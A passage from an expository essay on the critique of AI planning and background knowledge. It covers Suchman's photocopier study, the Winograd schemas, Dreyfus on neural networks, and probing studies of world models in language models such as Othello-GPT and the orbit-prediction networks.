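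They then found that the journal was larger than standard paper and asked for the same job with reduction. One of them predicted that a Start button would soon appear, and it did. The system skipped the instructions for opening the top and placing the journal, just as a helpful person would have done. But it had no record of their earlier actions and couldn't detect whether anything was on the glass. It skipped them because the smaller cover was closed, and the designer had assumed that a user who had closed it was ready to print.

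The same design caused a problem later, when the users had finished copying the journal onto loose pages and wanted to go on to the two-sided copies. They still described the job as copying a bound document, because that was their overall goal, and the system again displayed the instruction to raise the top. One of them raised and lowered it, hoping that "maybe it'll think we're done". Suchman notes that this would have worked if they had also opened and closed the smaller cover. They got past the instruction by changing their answer about whether the document was bound.

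#### A false alarm

Another pair asked for five copies of a bound document. After they copied the first page, a single sheet came out, and the display showed instructions to slide back the cover and remove the original. One of them pointed out that they should have five copies but had only one. The other asked, "What do we do then?" They studied the display for a long time.

Nothing was wrong. The sheet was the first page of the loose master copy, and the five copies would come later. An earlier display had included this explanation, but the users evidently hadn't taken it in. The display now showed the correct next step, which didn't help people who thought the last step had failed. Someone standing beside them would have heard their question and explained that the sheet was only the master copy. The machine couldn't respond because it had no access to the question, which is why the question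 appears in Suchman's first column.

#### A garden path

In the false alarm the users believed they had made a mistake when they hadn't. Suchman used "garden path" for the opposite case, in which users make a mistake and the machine's response seems to confirm that they have acted correctly. Two users wanted four copies of a document of several loose pages. They should have put all the pages into the automatic feeder together, as the instructions stated. But one of them put in only the first page, probably because older copiers took one page at a time. A simplified version of Suchman's record looks like this:

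| What the machine couldn't detect | What it could detect | What the users could see | Design rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user means to copy the pages one by one | There is paper in the feeder | An instruction to press Start | The originals are loaded |
| She wants four copies of page one | She selects Start | Four copies, and an instruction to remove the originals | The job is complete |
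| She takes out page one to make room for page two | The feeder is empty | An instruction to remove the copies | The originals have gone |
| She puts in page two to continue the job | There is paper in the feeder | The instruction to remove the originals again | The originals are still there |

After the first copies came out, the user asked, "So it made four of the first?" Anyone who knew the copier would have recognized her mistake from this question. She looked at the display for an answer, and its message that the copies had been made fitted both her interpretation and the designer's.

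When the instruction to remove the originals came back, she made sense of that too. She read it aloud and replied that she had moved the original and put in the second one. She was now waiting for the machine to copy page two, but it wouldn't continue until she took that page out. She treated the machine's responses much as Garfinkel's students had treated the random answers, except that these responses did follow from her actions.

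### Unequal access to the situation

The four columns show that the users and the machine had very different evidence. The users had the instructions, the pictures, the copier itself, the sheets coming out of it, their memory of earlier attempts and each other. The machine had its plan and the few changes in the second column. Suchman could follow what the users were trying to do, mostly from their talk, so their intentions weren't hidden from every observer.

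The users also brought habits from conversation that the machine's designer hadn't fully allowed for. They took a new instruction to mean that their last action had been correct. When nothing happened for a while, they assumed they hadn't finished, which was often a good guess. One pair had removed their documents from the feeder instead of taking the copies from the output tray. After 15 seconds without a response, they read the instruction again and found the mistake.

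Repeated instructions misled users more. Several closed the whole top of the machine when they should have closed only the small cover inside it. The program detected that the top was closed and again displayed the instruction to open it. When people repeat a request, they usually mean that the hearer has missed something or should do the same thing again. Here, the repeated instruction meant only that the program had returned to an earlier step. One user remarked that she hadn't slid anything to the left as the instruction required and had "just banged it down", but she and her partner still took the display as a sign that they had succeeded.

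Suchman also observed one user helping another. In the pair with the journal, one user read the instructions aloud while her partner carried them out. When the reader saw her partner struggling, she repeated the part about lifting up and to the left, and she later offered to read an instruction again. Her instructions had the same wording as the machine's, but she could time and repeat them according to what her partner was doing. The difference in this case therefore came from her access to the situation and her ability to use it. This is only one pair, but it is more direct evidence for premise 4 than the failures alone.

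### The debate of 1993

In 1993 Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied in *Cognitive Science* to Suchman and other writers on situated action. Simon had proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis with Newell, and he and Vera argued that situated action fitted it. Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, quotes their claim that complex human behaviour "can be and has been described and simulated effectively in physical symbol systems". They gave the example of driving a car, where a program could represent the driver's part in symbols by recognizing patterns on the road and applying rules about what to do.

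Vera and Simon have a good reply to anyone who thinks that a program made of symbols and rules can't respond to its circumstances. A program with the rule "if the car in front brakes, brake" responds to its circumstances every time the rule applies. But Suchman's complaint was about plans, and the braking rule contains symbols but no plan. Vera and Simon could therefore be right about symbols without weakening her claim that plans don't determine what people do.

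Clancey accepted that one can model anything with symbols, but denied that the model is therefore the mechanism. A tide table predicts when the harbour will fill but doesn't cause the tide. Similarly, a program may reproduce a driver's behaviour although nothing in her brain resembles the program's rules. Clancey thought Vera and Simon had confused symbols that people read and write, such as the words of a journal article, with processes in the nervous system. DNA is a code for the biologist who interprets it, even though the animal that contains it doesn't read it.

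Clancey also complained that Vera and Simon used "symbol system" too broadly. Rodney Brooks had built robots that reacted to their surroundings, intending them as an alternative to the symbolic approach, but Vera and Simon called them "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems". If the term covers those robots, he argued, it also covers vending machines and cats, and calling something a symbol system then gives an engineer no guidance on how to build it.

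Clancey proposed that perceiving and acting shape each other in the brain, without an intermediate stage in which the brain reasons about a description of the world. He took this idea from the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman. The claim is bolder and more speculative than Suchman needed, and Clancey acknowledged that she might find it uninteresting. He agreed with her that situated action doesn't imply rejecting plans. He thought the task was to explain how people create and use plans in activity they can already coordinate.

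Suchman and the computer scientist Philip Agre also replied in the journal. Suchman's short response kept to her question of how people use plans and other representations as they act. Agre's reply, *The Symbolic Worldview*, seems from its title to argue mainly that a view is hard to test if it can redescribe every proposed counterexample in its own terms. This seems a fair criticism of the broadest form of Vera and Simon's claim, but it doesn't apply to a particular symbolic program, whose predictions of drivers' behaviour can be tested.

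### Pengi

Agre had already helped to build Pengi, a program that acted without stored plans. He and David Chapman presented it in 1987. Pengi played the video game Pengo, in which the player moves a penguin around a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. The penguin can kill a bee by kicking a block at it, and the bees can kick blocks too.

A program like STRIPS would have trouble with this game, because the bees move unpredictably and a plan several steps long may be useless before the penguin has finished the second step. Pengi instead chose each action based on what was happening in the game at that moment. If a block lay between the penguin and a bee, the penguin could kick the block, or move around it first if it was on the wrong side.

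Pengi also represented things by their role in what the penguin was doing, such as "the bee that is chasing me" or "the block I am pushing", instead of keeping a full inventory of the maze as SHRDLU did of its table. When a different bee started chasing the penguin, the same representation applied to it, so the program could respond the same way without first identifying the bee.

The penguin in Pengi walks round a block, lines it up and kicks it at a bee, but the program contains no plan for the attack. Each move puts the penguin in a position where the next move is the obvious one. Someone watching would probably say that the penguin had planned the attack. Pengi therefore shows that behaviour can look planned without a plan producing it, as Suchman had suggested about people.

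Pengi shows only that a program can act without plans in a small game. Agre and Chapman had to decide in advance which aspects of the game mattered, much as Winograd had decided what to include in SHRDLU's world. They also gave Pengi information directly from the game program, so it didn't have to recognize a bee in a picture. Pengi had no plans, but they wrote explicit rules for what it should do in each kind of situation. Suchman's objection to planning is therefore separate from Winograd and Flores's objection to fixed domains, since Pengi avoided the first but not the second.

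Vera and Simon's broad definition of symbols would also cover Pengi's "the bee that is chasing me", because it stands for something and affects what the program does. This is compatible with the lesson about plans.

### How far the photocopier study reaches

The study gives good evidence about why the help system failed. Suchman traces each failure to a particular difference between what the users knew and what the machine could detect, and readers can check her analysis against the transcripts. The study doesn't show how often such failures happened, because Suchman chose tasks she knew to be difficult and didn't count successes and failures. She also didn't compare the system with another design.

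The study also doesn't test whether plans produce human action. Someone who thinks they do could say that the user with the loose pages was following a plan to copy a page, replace it with the next and repeat. That fairly describes what she did, and Suchman herself wrote that the user's conception of the procedure gave her the next action before any instruction appeared. They could add that people revise their plans when something unexpected happens, as PLANEX was supposed to allow Shakey to do. The recordings can't rule this out. They do show that the user's plan differed from the one the machine had assigned to her, and that the machine had no way of detecting the difference.

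Reviewing the 1987 book in *Book Reviews*, Ivan Leudar accepted Suchman's criticism of plans but asked what explains situated action itself. If people act sensibly without first deliberating, something must make their actions sensible, and he didn't think it was enough to say that "we just do it". He found a real gap, because Suchman described what people use, such as talk, gestures and the things around them, but didn't explain how a person picks out what matters. Pengi offers one possible mechanism, but only within a simple video game.

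Premise 4 limits the conclusion about machines. The copier's access was poor partly because it had few sensors. A device that counted the pages in the feeder could have asked the user whether a single page was her whole document. Suchman anticipated this and replied that some versions of the problem would be easier to test for than others. She was right that a designer can't add a sensor for every misunderstanding. But the more general remedy is to give the machine access to what users say, because Suchman herself discovered the misunderstandings from what users said.

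To answer "What do we do then?", the machine would have needed more than a microphone. It would have had to connect the question with the single sheet in the tray and the five copies the users expected, and to recognize that they had misunderstood the procedure. In 1985 no program could do this outside very narrow subjects. Suchman reasonably treated limited access as a feature of the machines she was writing about, but her study doesn't show that all machines must have this limit.

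Her strongest statement has a similar limit. She called the problem intractable for projects that rely on fixing the significance of instructions in advance. This applies to the help system, whose designer had decided beforehand what paper in the feeder would mean. It may not apply to a machine that can listen to the user, look at the sheet in the tray and revise its interpretation. Whether a language model running as an agent can do this reliably still has to be demonstrated.

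## Whether learning supplies the background that rules could not

Suchman's photocopier could respond only to circumstances its designer had foreseen, and Winograd and Flores saw a similar limit in programs generally. Their argument from background depends on the premise that a program has only as much background as its makers stated in it. Language models look like a counterexample. Nobody gave them a rule about guests and repairmen, but if someone repairing a refrigerator asks a current chatbot why there is water in it, the chatbot will probably talk about leaks, not drinks. The simplest reply to the critics is therefore that a network can learn from examples the background that nobody can write down. "Understanding" here means competent use, especially responding sensibly to what a speaker leaves unsaid.

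The opening essay of *The AI We Deserve* (Morozov and Eno, 2024), a Boston Review forum, discusses the critics who used to explain why artificial intelligence would never succeed. It says their position "seems in crisis" because generative AI works on principles far removed from the ones they attacked. In his response to the essay, Winograd objected that language models, like the older programs, don't care about anything, but he didn't defend the argument from background. *What's up with AI* (Winograd, 2025) again names care as the difference between people and computers.

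### An idea older than the critique

The idea that a machine could learn what nobody can state goes back to the 1950s. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a 1988 essay by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, describes the work of Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network called the perceptron. Rosenblatt thought intelligent behaviour would be hard to specify, so he considered it easier to build a system that could learn, and then investigate what it did, than to describe the behaviour first and design a system to match. By 1956 he had trained a perceptron to sort some simple patterns.

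In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical study of single-layer perceptrons. They showed, for example, that such a network needs an impractically large number of components to tell whether a picture contains an odd or even number of dots. The study also gave the impression that adding layers would be fruitless, though its proofs didn't cover networks with more layers. By 1970 hardly anyone was funding network research, and interest was only just returning when Winograd and Flores published their book in 1986.

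In *Thinking machines*, Winograd blamed the failures of artificial intelligence on the philosophy behind the programs, which he called "patchwork rationalism", and not on the details of circuits or logic. He made an exception for systems that developed through situated experience, so a machine that learned its background that way would not refute him.

*A More General Critique of AI*, a college project page, takes his critique to cover networks too, because it treats learning as a history of interaction with an environment. The page asks whether bringing a computer to the level of a five-year-old would mean leaving it switched on for five years. Training a language model takes much less time, but it also gives the model a different kind of history. A child learns what milk does by spilling it, while a model in its first stage of training gets only what people have written about spilled milk.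 The reply has to show that this is enough.

### What counts as the same type

The Dreyfus brothers welcomed neural networks because rule-based programs assumed that anyone who understands a subject has a theory of it, and attempts to write such theories for everyday life kept running into exceptions. *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, a set of notes on a talk by Dreyfus (1998), gives the example of someone with a giant cookie, who is an exception to a rule of common sense, and a cookie monster, who is an exception to that exception. Minsky once guessed that common sense would take about 100,000 facts, but a generation later he called the problem the hardest science had ever undertaken.

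A network needs no such theory. Dreyfus and Dreyfus cited as an example a network that Geoffrey Hinton trained on family relationships without specifying anyone's generation or nationality. After training, a few of its units corresponded roughly to those features, but most corresponded to nothing that anyone could name. The brothers thought such networks might show that people, too, behave intelligently without a theory of the world.

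They then asked how a network would generalize from its examples. Everyone agreed that an intelligent network had to do this, giving the same response to new cases of the same type, but a set of examples can fit more than one type. The numbers 2, 4, 8 might continue with 16, if each number is double the last, or with 14, if the steps between them are 2, 4 and 6. Most people will say 16, but nothing in the three numbers makes 14 wrong. A network that says 14 has still generalized, though in a way that people don't find natural.

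Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) illustrated this in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* with a story they called a legend. In the story, the US army trained a network to recognize tanks hidden among trees. It did well, even on photographs it had not been trained on, but failed completely on a new set. Someone then noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one. The network had learned to detect shadows.

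A designer can prevent this by restricting the generalizations a network can make. The brothers argued that the good sense then belongs to the designer, who has built it in for one context, and that it won't help the network in another. Without such restrictions, the network may base its generalizations on shadows. They concluded that a network would generalize as people do only if it shared people's sense of what is appropriate. They thought this would require our needs, desires and emotions, and a body like ours that can move and get hurt. In 1992 they added that the network would have to share our socialization.

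### Learning from people who already have the background

The Dreyfus brothers overlook the possibility that the examples themselves could carry the human sense of relevance. A surveyor can use an aerial photograph to plot the path people have worn across a park to a station, even if he has never walked there or needed to catch a train. The path shows which route suits the people who use it, and text similarly shows what its writers found worth mentioning. A language model that continues 2, 4, 8 with 14 will usually have a larger error than one that continues it with 16, because people usually write 16. Training therefore pushes the model toward continuations that people find natural, although it has no body that makes them natural.

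The 1992 paper also predicted that networks that start from different weights may agree on every training case and yet respond completely differently to new ones, which would leave little reason to trust any of them. For language models this seems largely wrong. Models from different companies start from different random weights but still mostly agree about ordinary matters, such as whether an umbrella is more useful in rain or in fog. The brothers had in mind networks trained on perhaps tens of thousands of cases, which leave far more possibilities open than trillions of tokens do. Models may still diverge in unusual cases, where the training text provides less evidence.

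Dreyfus and Dreyfus recommended training networks the way people learn chess, so that the networks would generalize properly. A beginner follows rules about material and control of the centre, and after long experience simply sees the right move. They wanted networks to move from rules to examples in the same way. Developers of language models have more or less reversed this order, giving the network an enormous number of examples first and instructions afterward.

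*Summarizing 20th century discussions* (digikar99) extends the objection to reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts itself according to the rewards it receives. In a game, the rules determine the reward. Ordinary life provides no objective answer, so a programmer would need a rule specifying how satisfying each action is in each situation. People neither have nor need that rule, because they sense directly, through their needs and emotions, whether they are behaving appropriately.

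This would be a serious problem if programmers had to write the rule, but developers can ask people to compare replies instead. One reply to a widow might begin with the forms for closing her husband's account, and another with sympathy for her loss. A rater can prefer the second without being able to state a general rule for condolences, and training can use that preference. Emotions still play the role the passage describes, but they are the rater's emotions.

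Raters usually also have written guidelines, which bring back the difficulty of stating the background in rules. Winograd thinks it naive to assume that people can articulate human values in general. In his view, talk of values tempts us to believe that we can state what matters once and for all and then optimize for that statement. A guideline that replies should be brief, for example, may suit most customers and still be wrong for the widow. So developers avoid having to state the background only to the extent that they rely on people's reactions to particular cases rather than on rules that summarize those reactions.

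Hubert Dreyfus later became more favourable to neural networks. In an essay drawing on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he described skills as dispositions to respond to situations that need no mental representations. He called the resulting connection between a person and the world the intentional arc, and wrote that simulated neural networks have crucial structural features of it. Sharkey, who follows the philosopher Bernard Lonergan, thinks Dreyfus neglected consciousness and intentionality, which made him too receptive to such systems. This objection doesn't bear much on competent use, which a network might have without consciousness or intentionality.

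### One word in a sentence

Researchers needed a way to find out whether a program had picked up unstated knowledge. In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test based on Winograd's old sentences about the councilmen and the demonstrators. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* explains it with this pair:

- I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was full.
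- I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was empty.

In the sentence "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was full," "it" refers to the cup. If "full" is changed to "empty," "it" refers to the bottle. The two sentences have the same grammar, so grammar alone can't explain the change in reference. Anyone who knows that pouring fills one container and drains the other can easily tell what "it" refers to in each. Levesque and his colleagues called such a pair a Winograd schema.

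Pairing the questions defeats some shortcuts. A program that always chooses the nearest noun will answer "cup" both times and be right once, so over many pairs it scores 50%, the same as guessing. The designers also tried to make their few hundred schemas "Google-proof", so that searching for the words wouldn't reveal the answer. ELIZA had shown how easily people are impressed, so the designers wanted to avoid the weakness of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine passes if a human judge mistakes it for a person. Browning and LeCun report in *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023) that the designers argued only a system capable of thinking "in the full-bodied sense" would pass.

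The test seemed at first to confirm the critics' view, since the winning program in a 2016 competition got 58% of the sentences right. The researcher Oren Etzioni joked that a machine that couldn't tell what "it" referred to was unlikely to take over the world.

Large language models then improved quickly. In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3 was right on nearly 90% of a standard set of schemas. By the end of 2021, other models had reached about 97%, roughly the human score, on the schemas in SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests. Browning and LeCun report that by 2021 the test's designers conceded that language models had soundly defeated it, even though the models still seemed to lack common sense.

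### Sports cars and mail trucks

Some of the schemas were easier than their designers thought. One sentence says that a sports car passed a mail truck "because it was going faster", and its twin replaces "faster" with "slower". A network trained on a lot of English text will have learned to associate "fast" with "sports car" and "slow" with "mail truck". It can use those associations to decide what "it" refers to in both sentences, without working out what happens when one vehicle passes another.

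Researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence tried to repair the test in 2019. They paid people online to write new pairs of sentences and used a fairly simple program to discard any sentence it could solve too easily. The result, WinoGrande, had 44,000 sentences. Models that had matched people on the original schemas did much worse on it. Within about two years, the best models scored close to 90% after extra training on thousands of its examples, compared with about 94% for people. Quanta Magazine attributes the improvement almost entirely to larger networks and more training data.

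The filtering had created a new problem, because it removed some sentences without removing their twins. In a follow-up study, models had to answer both twins correctly to get credit, and they did much worse than people. This scoring is stricter because a program that always chooses the nearest noun gets half the sentences right but none of the pairs, and random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs on average.

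Even this scoring wouldn't catch the sports car shortcut, which gives the right answer to both twins. A better check reverses the facts, as in "The mail truck passed the sports car because it was going faster." The associations still favour the sports car, but the answer is now the mail truck. A model that gets many such reversed sentences right is probably using the situations they describe. The follow-up study tested models that are now several generations old, so its result is better evidence about how to design a test than about what current models can do.

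The Quanta column, published when these scores were new, concluded that a machine exposed only to language can't come to understand the world. Its example was that vehicles are objects, a fact people take for granted and are unlikely to have written down anywhere in the training text. The column suggested giving machines some of the basic knowledge of space and time that infants seem to be born with, and testing them on that first.

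The premise about the text is probably true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Few people write that two cars can't occupy the same place, but accident reports, parking disputes and driving lessons would read very differently if two cars could. A network can learn from such a pattern even if no sentence states it. The column is right that a high score doesn't prove a network has learned this way, but a low score on the reversed sentences would be good evidence that it hadn't.

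### Whether the test ever measured common sense

The philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, think the idea behind the test was mistaken. It seemed to measure common sense only because of an older picture of language, which they associate with symbolic AI. SHRDLU illustrates this picture well, since it chose between two readings of a command by checking its model of the blocks. If all readers work this way, anyone who interprets an ambiguous sentence correctly must store the relevant knowledge of the world separately.

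Browning and LeCun say that most language model researchers reject this picture. Without that picture, choosing the right meaning for "it" shows only that a system is competent with language. They conclude more broadly that no test conducted in language is likely to reveal much about common sense or genuine intelligence.

The narrower claim is persuasive, because the sports car example shows how someone could interpret a sentence correctly while knowing little about traffic. The broader claim goes too far. Suppose a man telephones a fire station because a pan of oil is burning on his stove, and says he is about to throw water on it. The operator tells him to turn off the heat and cover the pan. Her advice shows common sense, even though she gives it entirely in words. If she gives good advice to hundreds of callers with different problems, it would be strange to say that this reveals only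 her competence with language. Browning and LeCun could reply that she learned about fires from experience in kitchens. That may explain where her knowledge came from, but it isn't a reason to doubt that she has it.

Admirers of language models can fairly suspect the critics of changing the standard once machines met it. In 2016 sceptics could cite failure on the Winograd schemas as evidence that machines lacked common sense. When machines passed, critics treated the schemas as a test of something less important. Passing should count as some evidence of common sense if failing counted as evidence that machines lacked it.

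How much it counts depends on why the critics rejected the test. If a school discovers that the answers to an exam were printed on the back of the paper, it can fairly set another one, because the exam was flawed whoever sat it. The shortcut with the sports car is a flaw of this kind. But if a school declared every written exam worthless as soon as a particular pupil passed one, it would have to tell her what she could do to satisfy it. Browning and LeCun's conclusion about all linguistic tests comes close to this, and they would need to name some other test that a machine could pass.

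Winograd and Flores, however, never offered the Winograd schemas as a test. Winograd's pair of sentences dates from his work on SHRDLU. The Dreyfus brothers' demand for a humanlike body and emotions also predates the test, so critics can't be accused of inventing that requirement after language models passed.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Researchers have since asked language models and people questions about everyday situations to find out what produces correct answers. The models sometimes answered correctly for the wrong reason. In other cases they made apparently catastrophic mistakes because they applied the wrong picture of the situation. These mistakes often resembled human ones.

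When a model gives the usual solution to a riddle whose wording has been changed, the error is hard to interpret because people may make the same kind of mistake. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. The question looks so much like a familiar one that they answer the familiar one. Nobody concludes from this that they don't understand the story. Any difference between people and models should appear afterward, when a person hears "It was Noah" and immediately sees the mistake. A fair test of a model would therefore include follow-up questions as well as first answers.

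Psychologists have used tasks such as the Winograd schemas on the assumption that people solve them by imagining the situation. But if associations are sometimes enough for a machine, they may sometimes be enough for a person too. An inattentive reader might well choose the sports car just because sports cars are associated with speed.

### What learned background leaves out

Language models' success on the Winograd schemas is weak evidence that they have common sense, but it is strong evidence against the premise that a program has only the background its makers stated. Even the shortcut relies on the fact that sports cars are fast, which no programmer at OpenAI entered. Nor did anyone enter the fact that pouring fills cups. The models learned both from text. The premise is true of SHRDLU and expert systems but false of learned systems.

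The argument's first premise, that a program works in a domain of objects and properties fixed by its makers, is mostly false of language models. The makers of a language model choose its tokens and training text, but they don't give it a list of the things that exist.

The success of neural networks hasn't refuted the claim that nobody can state the background fully. It slightly strengthens the claim, because the machines that handle the background best are the ones whose makers stopped trying to state it. The Quanta column treats the futility of programming in every unwritten assumption as a lesson the field has already learned. The claim that understanding language depends on a background also stands, because the test presupposed it.

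Dreyfus and Dreyfus's claim about bodies and needs is partly refuted, because a network can acquire much of our sense of relevance from text written by people who have bodies and needs. But text has gaps. Dreyfus and Dreyfus noted that people give unreliable answers when asked what they would do in a described situation that calls for hammering or conversation, and that their answers even change with the wording of the description. Training text contains many such statements, so it will include more about how people think they hold a hammer than about how they actually hold it. Recordings of people at work could help with this more than further text would.

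Some background also belongs to a single place. In one family's kitchen, the left burner lights only if someone holds the knob down, and nobody mentions the brother's old restaurant at dinner. A guest who stays for a month picks up both facts, perhaps without putting them into words. No training text contains them, so a language model could learn them only from what the family tells it or what it can observe while in use. Because its weights usually don't change during use, it has to keep what it learns as written notes. The model is then in much the same position as an expert system, because the only background it has about this kitchen is what someone, possibly the model itself, has stated.

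## What has been found inside language models

A network can learn much of its background from text, but its answers don't show what form that background takes. The same answer can come from a stored association between "fast" and "sports car" or from a working model of traffic. Researchers therefore examine the network's internal states while it runs. In this research, "understanding" mostly means having an inner model.

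### Probes and interventions

Researchers can record all the numbers in a network's vectors exactly, which nobody can do for a brain, but a person cannot tell what the numbers represent by reading them. A probe is a small separate program trained to predict a particular fact from those numbers. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network trained on recipes keeps track of whether the oven is on. She runs it on thousands of recipes, records the numbers at each step, and labels each step "on" or "off". She then trains a probe on most of these examples and tests it on the rest. She should also train the same kind of probe on an untrained network for comparison, because even random weights preserve some information about the text.

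A successful probe shows that the numbers contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, the mud on a car's wheels carries information about where the car has been but plays no part in steering it.

In an intervention, the researcher leaves the recipe alone and changes the numbers partway through the calculation, so that the probe reads "off" instead of "on". If the network then continues with "preheat the oven" instead of "put the cake in", the numbers affected its output the way a record of the oven's state would. This is better evidence than a correlation, just as a drug trial is better evidence than a survey of people who already take the drug.

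### A board recovered from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used both methods on a network trained on the board game Othello. Each disc a player places must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore shows where each disc was placed, but not its current colour.

Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from such lists. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move, and it was given no information about the rules or the layout of the board. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any of the games that began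 with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 25% or more for similar probes on an untrained network. For the intervention, they took 2,000 positions and altered the network's numbers until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. If the network used this information, its predictions should have changed to the moves legal on the altered board.

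The researchers counted as errors both the legal moves that the network left out and the illegal ones that it included. Its new predictions averaged 0.12 errors for positions that legal play could have produced and 0.06 for positions that legal play could not have produced. Its original predictions would have averaged about 2.6 errors by the same standard. The result for impossible positions is especially good evidence because the network could not have encountered them in training.

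Simple probes, which only take a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model, had done badly at identifying black and white discs. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that they work well when trained to identify whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. This distinction is more useful for finding legal moves, since a player has to trap the opponent's discs whatever their colour. Agre and Chapman had designed Pengi to represent things by their role, and Othello-GPT learned to do so in training.

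In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. These experiments refute the claim that predicting the next token can teach a network only which tokens tend to occur together. But Othello has a small board and exact rules, and the networks had millions of games to learn from.

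### Good directions from a bad map

A network can also predict well without an accurate model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

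Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. They turned the start and end points of real rides into lists of directions, such as "east, north, north", and trained networks to predict the next direction. By the usual measures, the network trained on the shortest routes between the points had learned the map. It almost always chose a legal turn, and 97% of the routes it produced for new trips were the shortest possible. A probe could identify the current intersection from the network's internal numbers 91% of the time.

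Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network treated different routes to the same place as equivalent. If two taxis reach an intersection, one from the south and one from the west, and both are going to the same address, the same directions are open to both from there. The network often allowed different directions for each, and it scored only 0.10 on this test, where a true map would score 1. The researchers also used directions generated by another of their networks to draw the map it seemed to imply. The map included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist in Manhattan.

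These faults mattered when the taxi had to take a detour. The network trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its trips when it could follow its own directions. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with other legal ones, it often failed to recover and completed only about two thirds of its trips.

However, another network, trained on random routes, still completed 74% of its trips when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns at random. Its training routes had shown what happens after all sorts of turns, including pointless ones. The researchers had drawn the map implied by this network's routes, and it was very strange, so even a map like that can be good enough for most detours.

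Vafa and colleagues found a similar difference in Othello. The network trained on random games passed their tests and handled unexpected moves. A network trained on championship games did neither, although a probe could recover much of the board from it too. Expert players rarely make bad moves, so their games provide little evidence about what happens after one.

The tests on large language models used seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed each person's seat. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, scoring only 0.21 on consistency. This shows that a model can solve every fully specified puzzle and still be inconsistent on partly specified ones. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

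### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between the sun and each planet,

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

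They trained it on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then gave it some examples of the forces on planets and trained it a little further to predict the rest. A network that already used Newton's law should have needed few examples, but its predictions were poor. The researchers also searched for a formula that fitted its predictions in five different samples of solar systems, and each sample gave a different formula. One was

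$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't even mention the distance. When they repeated the search with a comparison program that had the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

Unlike probing, this method tests what a network can learn next. The same researchers applied it to Othello and found that when a network reconstructed the board incorrectly, the wrong board often allowed the same moves as the right one. The network seems to have kept only as much of the board as it needed to find legal moves. Even so, pretraining on Othello helped a network learn to tell which player had more discs. It reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a network of the same design without that training.

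*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argued that the orbit network failed partly because of how it received its data. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens. The network began with no information that token 3,000 lies next to token 3,001, and it never learned the layout of space very accurately. Liu and colleagues used continuous numbers instead and added random error during training so that small mistakes wouldn't build up.

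They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With only two, a probe recovered the force almost exactly. With a hundred, it recovered the force less well but found the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly. A standard approximation in physics explains why the number of positions matters:

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term depends on the acceleration $\vec a_t$, and therefore on the force, and it bends the path toward the sun. A network given only two positions has to work out this term to predict accurately, but one given a hundred can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

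Liu and colleagues call the second network a curve-fitter and the first a physicist. "Curve-fitter" undersells the second network, whose ellipses are a good model of an orbit and gave better long-range predictions than the forces did. It would be odd to say that Kepler understood nothing about planets, but one can use Newton's law, and not Kepler's ellipses alone, to predict how a planet will move if another star passes nearby. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and did not intervene on the force, so they showed that the network contained information about the force but gave less evidence of how the network used it.

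Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran a smaller test on three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, and had to supply the missing values. Most results were poor. Such models can state Newton's law, but the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces, so a model had to infer that the law was relevant before applying it.

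### A rhyme chosen before the line

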